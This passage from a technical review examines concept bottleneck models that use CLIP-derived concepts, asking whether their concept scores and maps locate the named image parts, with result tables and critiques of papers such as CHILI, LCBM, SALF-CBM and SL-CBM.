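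The concept predictions worsened more. On MonuMAI, their mean average precision fell from 81.5% to 47.2% when only 5% of the images had concept labels and masks. With masks on 5% of the images but concept labels on all of them, it was 77.2%. A few dozen masks can therefore train a model to use the right regions, but it needs many more concept labels to learn to recognise the concepts.

Accuracy also depends on the underlying network. With the CLIP transformer, EA-CBM classified 86.0% of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 79.7% for the sequential CBM and 66.0% for PGCM. With the convolutional version of CLIP, EA-CBM fell to 54.3%, below the sequential CBM's 60.3% and ProtoCBM's 68.9%. The paper tests EA-CBM without region losses only on the transformer, so the region losses or the rest of the design could have caused this drop.

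## Do concepts taken from vision-language models land in the right place?

Many recent CBMs take their concepts from vision-language models, which avoids labelling by hand. But the concept scores that the CBMs learn from often reflect the kind of object in the image more than the part the concept names. Scoring small areas of the image separately seems to help, but the tests so far lack the controls needed to confirm this.

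### Concepts without hand labels

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced human annotators with two existing models: GPT-3, a language model, and CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too similar to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly finds in the training images.
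2. CLIP turns each training image xᵢ and each concept phrase tⱼ into a vector. The product of the two, Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ), measures how well the phrase fits the image.
3. A linear layer on top of an existing network learns concept scores that rise and fall with CLIP's scores across the training images. The method drops any concept that this layer can't reproduce well.
4. A second linear layer predicts the label, using only 25 to 35 concepts per class.

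The resulting models were nearly as accurate as standard networks, scoring 74.3% against 76.7% on CUB and 72.0% against 76.1% on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects. The recipe also works in specialised fields. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applied a similar one to collapsed lungs, using GPT-4o and a version of CLIP trained on medical images. CLIP has become the usual choice, appearing in 28 of the 29 concept-based models listed in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025).

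### One score for the whole image

CLIP scores how well the whole image matches "long tail", so features other than the tail can raise the score. CLIP learned by picking out the right caption for each image. If captions that mention long tails mostly accompany pictures of magpies, a magpie's head is also good evidence for "long tail". This explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require counting how often concepts occur together in CLIP's captions.

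A CBM trained on such scores has the same problem. When correlated head and tail concepts are accurately labelled by hand, a predictor of the tail concept that uses only the tail fits the training data at least as well as one that uses the head. But if CLIP's score for the tail concept depends on the head, the tail-only predictor fits worse. Training then favours the wrong evidence, much as it does with class-level labels on CUB.

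Some concepts also refer to things outside the object. If GPT-3 is asked what is seen around a duck, it might list "water", and a good saliency map for that concept should mark the background. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided such concepts on CUB by asking GPT-3 only for important features.

### Does CLIP notice when a part is missing?

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP's score for a part depends on the part being visible. They chose pairs of classes, such as tiger cats and gondolas, and for each pair a concept that is typical of the first class but absent from the second, such as "tail". They compared CLIP's average score for the concept in three groups of images.

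| Dataset | First class, part visible | First class, part not visible | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonuMAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

Changing the class lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.4 points, but the score changed by less than 0.2 points when the part was not visible. Images without the part scored higher than images with it in 40% of comparisons on MonuMAI and ImageNet, and in 50% on CUB. If the score were unrelated to the part, this figure would be 50%.

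The test covers only nine or ten combinations per dataset. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that images without the part include more close-ups, which may raise their scores. On CUB, the test relied on an automatic object detector to determine whether the part was visible. One of the concepts is "brown or grayish body", and almost every photograph of a bird shows its body, so some of the "absent" cases are probably detector errors. Such errors would make the two groups look alike even if CLIP's scores did respond to missing parts. The ImageNet result is stronger because it uses part outlines.

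Selected examples from other papers are mixed. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) includes an example in which SpLiCE, a method that describes images with CLIP concepts, gives "protester" and "chimney" for a person holding a laptop. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports that, for one bird species, the map for "a blue-gray body" falls on the bird, while the map for the unrelated concept "a red face" barely does. But a body makes up most of a bird, so this doesn't show that CLIP can distinguish the bird's parts.

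### Splitting CLIP's score by attention head

To reduce these errors, Kazmierczak and colleagues developed CHILI, which tries to separate evidence from the part itself and evidence from its surroundings. It uses the structure of CLIP's vision transformer, which passes information between image patches through units called attention heads. The score for image I and phrase T is a sum of contributions from each patch i, head h and layer l, plus a remainder ε:

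S(I, T) = Σ_l Σ_h Σᵢ A(l, h, i) + ε.

Each head therefore has its own map of contributions. CHILI processes these maps in four steps:

1. **Smooth the maps.** A median filter removes isolated peaks, because vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in a few arbitrary patches.
2. **Weigh the heads.** On training images with part outlines, the method marks the patches where a head's map is above its average. It measures their overlap with the outline as intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. The head's weight w is the average of 1 − e^(−α·IoU), where α is a constant, so heads that mark the right part get more weight.
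3. **Split each map.** The "object" component is w times the smoothed map, and the "context" component is 1 − w times the map.
4. **Add up the object components.** Their sum replaces CLIP's full score in the CBM.

The separation is only partial because each head has one weight for all its patches. Suppose one head contributes 3 from the part and 1 from elsewhere and has a weight of 0.8, while another contributes 1 from the part and 5 from elsewhere and has a weight of 0.2. Weighting raises the part's share of the score from 40% (4/10) to only 59% (2.6/4.4). The decomposition also does not account for information that earlier layers have moved between patches, so a contribution from a tail patch may describe the animal's head.

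The table shows how well the scores separate images that have the part from images of the same class that don't (an AUC of 0.5 is chance), and how accurately a CBM predicts the label from those scores.

| Dataset | AUC, full score | AUC, CHILI | Label accuracy, full score | Label accuracy, CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonuMAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.6% | 72.8% |
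| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.1% | 64.9% |

CHILI improved detection on all three datasets, but the results are still close to chance. The average IoU of its maps for parts of ImageNet objects rose only from 46.2% to 47.7%. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that accuracy on CUB hardly fell because evidence from the object already dominated. Another possible explanation, given the AUC of 0.533, is that the new scores still mostly reflect the species. CHILI also needs part outlines to calculate the weights, so it requires some of the annotation work that CLIP was meant to save.

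### How much of the score survives without the part?

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (August 2025) blacked out the box around each named part and measured how much of the concept score remained. It compared the label-free CBM with VLG-CBM, which gets its concept labels from an object detector, and with its own model, LCBM.

| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
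| CUB | 87% | 90% | 79% |
| ImageNet animals | 94% | 99% | 88% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin diseases) | 81% | 89% | 66% |

These percentages make the models look less sensitive than they are. The paper first converts each raw score s to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a neutral score of 0 becomes 0.5. On CUB, the reported ratios and differences imply that the label-free CBM's average fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. Even if the raw score had fallen to 0, the converted average would have kept 58% of its original value (0.5/0.86). Converting the averages back to raw scores gives a fall from about 1.8 to 1.1, or roughly 40%. For LCBM, the drop was nearly 60%.

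However, the paper doesn't report what happens when a different area is blacked out, so the black box itself may have caused some of the drop. Raman and colleagues did include this control, and found that a label-free CBM's scores on CUB changed almost equally whichever part they hid.

LCBM cuts the image into overlapping patches and uses CLIP to score how well each concept fits each patch. It also learns one prototype per concept, a vector that represents how the concept typically looks. For each patch, only the prototypes of the concepts with the highest CLIP scores (seven on CUB) are candidates. The similarity between a prototype and each patch gives a map of where the concept should be, and a training loss pulls the concept's actual evidence towards that map.

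The loss measures this evidence with the Grad-CAM formula, before the step that removes negative values, so LCBM does well on Grad-CAM tests partly because it was trained for them. On CUB, LCBM's highlighted area contained the part's annotated point in 72% of cases, compared with 65% for the label-free CBM. But the IoU with the part's box rose only from 28% to 30%. This figure and the share of the box covered imply that LCBM's highlighted areas were about three quarters larger than the label-free CBM's. The improvement was clearer on photographs of cars, where the IoU rose from 18% to 30%.

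VLG-CBM shows that better concept labels don't necessarily improve localisation. GPT-4o judged that 68% of the concepts contributing most to VLG-CBM's predictions on CUB were in the image, compared with 45% for the label-free CBM. Yet VLG-CBM's highlighted areas contained the right point in only 54% of cases. Its detector finds boxes around the concepts, but the model uses them only to learn whether a concept is present.

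### Drawing a red circle around each place

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) introduced SALF-CBM, which gets location information from CLIP without cutting up the image. The method draws a red circle at each of 49 grid positions in turn and uses CLIP to score how well each concept fits the circled image. This works because CLIP tends to focus on circled areas. A layer on top of an existing network then learns to reproduce these scores as a 7 by 7 map for each concept. Pooling each map gives one concept score, and a sparse linear layer predicts the label from the pooled scores. A weighted sum of the concept maps can therefore serve as a class map.

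CLIP still processes the image outside the circle, so its score for "long tail" may depend on the species even when the circle is around a foot. The training loss wouldn't necessarily correct this, because it compares scores for each concept and position across images but never compares two positions in the same image. If the species affects CLIP's score much more than the circle's position does, a flat map that is high for every long-tailed species would fit the target well.

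Benou and Riklin Raviv compared SALF-CBM's maps with those from common attribution methods on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with object outlines.

| Map | Pixels classified correctly | Mean IoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 68.5% | 46.6% | 73.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.3% | 53.3% | 83.9% |
| FullGrad | 73.0% | 55.8% | 88.4% |
| SALF-CBM | 76.9% | 58.3% | 85.3% |

This test is the closest thing to a comparison between these CLIP-based models and standard networks, and SALF-CBM did best on two of the three measures. But the concepts tested were phrases such as "an image of a goose", so the test shows whether a map covers the whole goose, not whether a map for "orange bill" covers the bill. According to the paper, FullGrad's map is roughly the same whichever class one asks about, yet it had the best average precision, so the test rewards finding the main object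 in general.

The advantage may also come from CLIP rather than from the bottleneck. Kazmierczak and colleagues used CLIP's attention-head maps without a CBM and classified 76.8% of pixels correctly on ImageNet objects, with a mean IoU of 57.1%. These figures are almost the same as SALF-CBM's, although the two studies may have used different images.

SALF-CBM also lets users edit a concept in one area of an image. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and increasing "a flashing light" in the area around the traffic light corrected the label. The correction doesn't show that location matters to the prediction. If the model averages each map before predicting the label, the same increase over an equally large area of sky would have the same effect.

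### Class maps from concept maps

*SL-CBM* (January 2026) also builds its maps into the model, but learns from concept labels. It computes a map for every concept from CLIP's features for each patch, and a second set of concept scores from CLIP's summary of the whole image. An attention module combines the two before a linear layer predicts the class. The class map is a weighted sum of the concept maps alone, so it leaves out what the whole-image summary adds to the prediction.

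The paper compares SL-CBM with PCBM, which adds concepts to an already trained network, and CSS, another CBM based on CLIP. The comparison uses RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten classes and outlines for 18 attributes. PCBM and CSS both needed Grad-CAM to produce maps.

| Model | IoU with the concept's region | Share of the highlighted area inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| PCBM, ResNet-50 | 6.2% | 21.6% |
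| PCBM, vision transformer | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| CSS | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | 16.2% | 44.6% |

Although the paper says SL-CBM outperforms the other methods in this test, CSS has a slightly higher IoU. SL-CBM does better on the last measure, but that measure doesn't penalise a map for missing most of the region. The paper doesn't compare SL-CBM with a standard network.

In an intervention test on CUB, correcting concepts improved SL-CBM's species predictions but made those of PCBM and CSS worse. The paper attributes this difference to SL-CBM's better locality. SL-CBM also had higher concept accuracy (84%, compared with 69% for PCBM and 59% for CSS), and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of locality from that of accuracy.

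### Concepts discovered without names

Some CBMs find recurring patterns in a vision model's features and name them afterwards, instead of starting from a list of concepts. They often find these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each set of features from a small selection of learned patterns. Alshami and colleagues tested three models of this kind (DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM), along with SALF-CBM and D-CBM, which groups similar image segments.

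The discovered concepts have no annotated regions, so the benchmark can't check whether their maps are in the right place. It measures semantic coherence instead, which is high if a concept's map marks similar-looking things in different images. Coherence was low for all five models. It was lower on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where the parts are small, than on CUB. The table gives the results for COCO's everyday scenes. The last column shows the share of concepts whose strongest examples fall into clearly separate visual groups.

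| Model | Semantic coherence | Concepts with several visual groups |
|---|---|---|
| MSAE | 0.349 | 39% |
| CFM | 0.267 | 33% |
| D-CBM | 0.194 | 38% |
| DN-CBM | 0.185 | 62% |
| SALF-CBM | 0.160 | 65% |

Alshami and colleagues suggest two reasons why some concepts in MSAE and CFM stayed coherent even on the datasets with small parts. Both models use a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and fine patterns together in nested groups. CFM also uses features from individual image patches, whereas most of the other models use a summary of the whole image, which loses spatial detail.

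The results support the first reason better than the second. MSAE had the highest average coherence, but the paper doesn't describe it as using patch-level features. SALF-CBM keeps a map for every concept, yet it had the lowest coherence on COCO. The models also differ in their underlying networks, their number of concepts and the way the benchmark computes their maps. Training the same autoencoder once on patch features and once on whole-image summaries would show whether keeping the patches helps.
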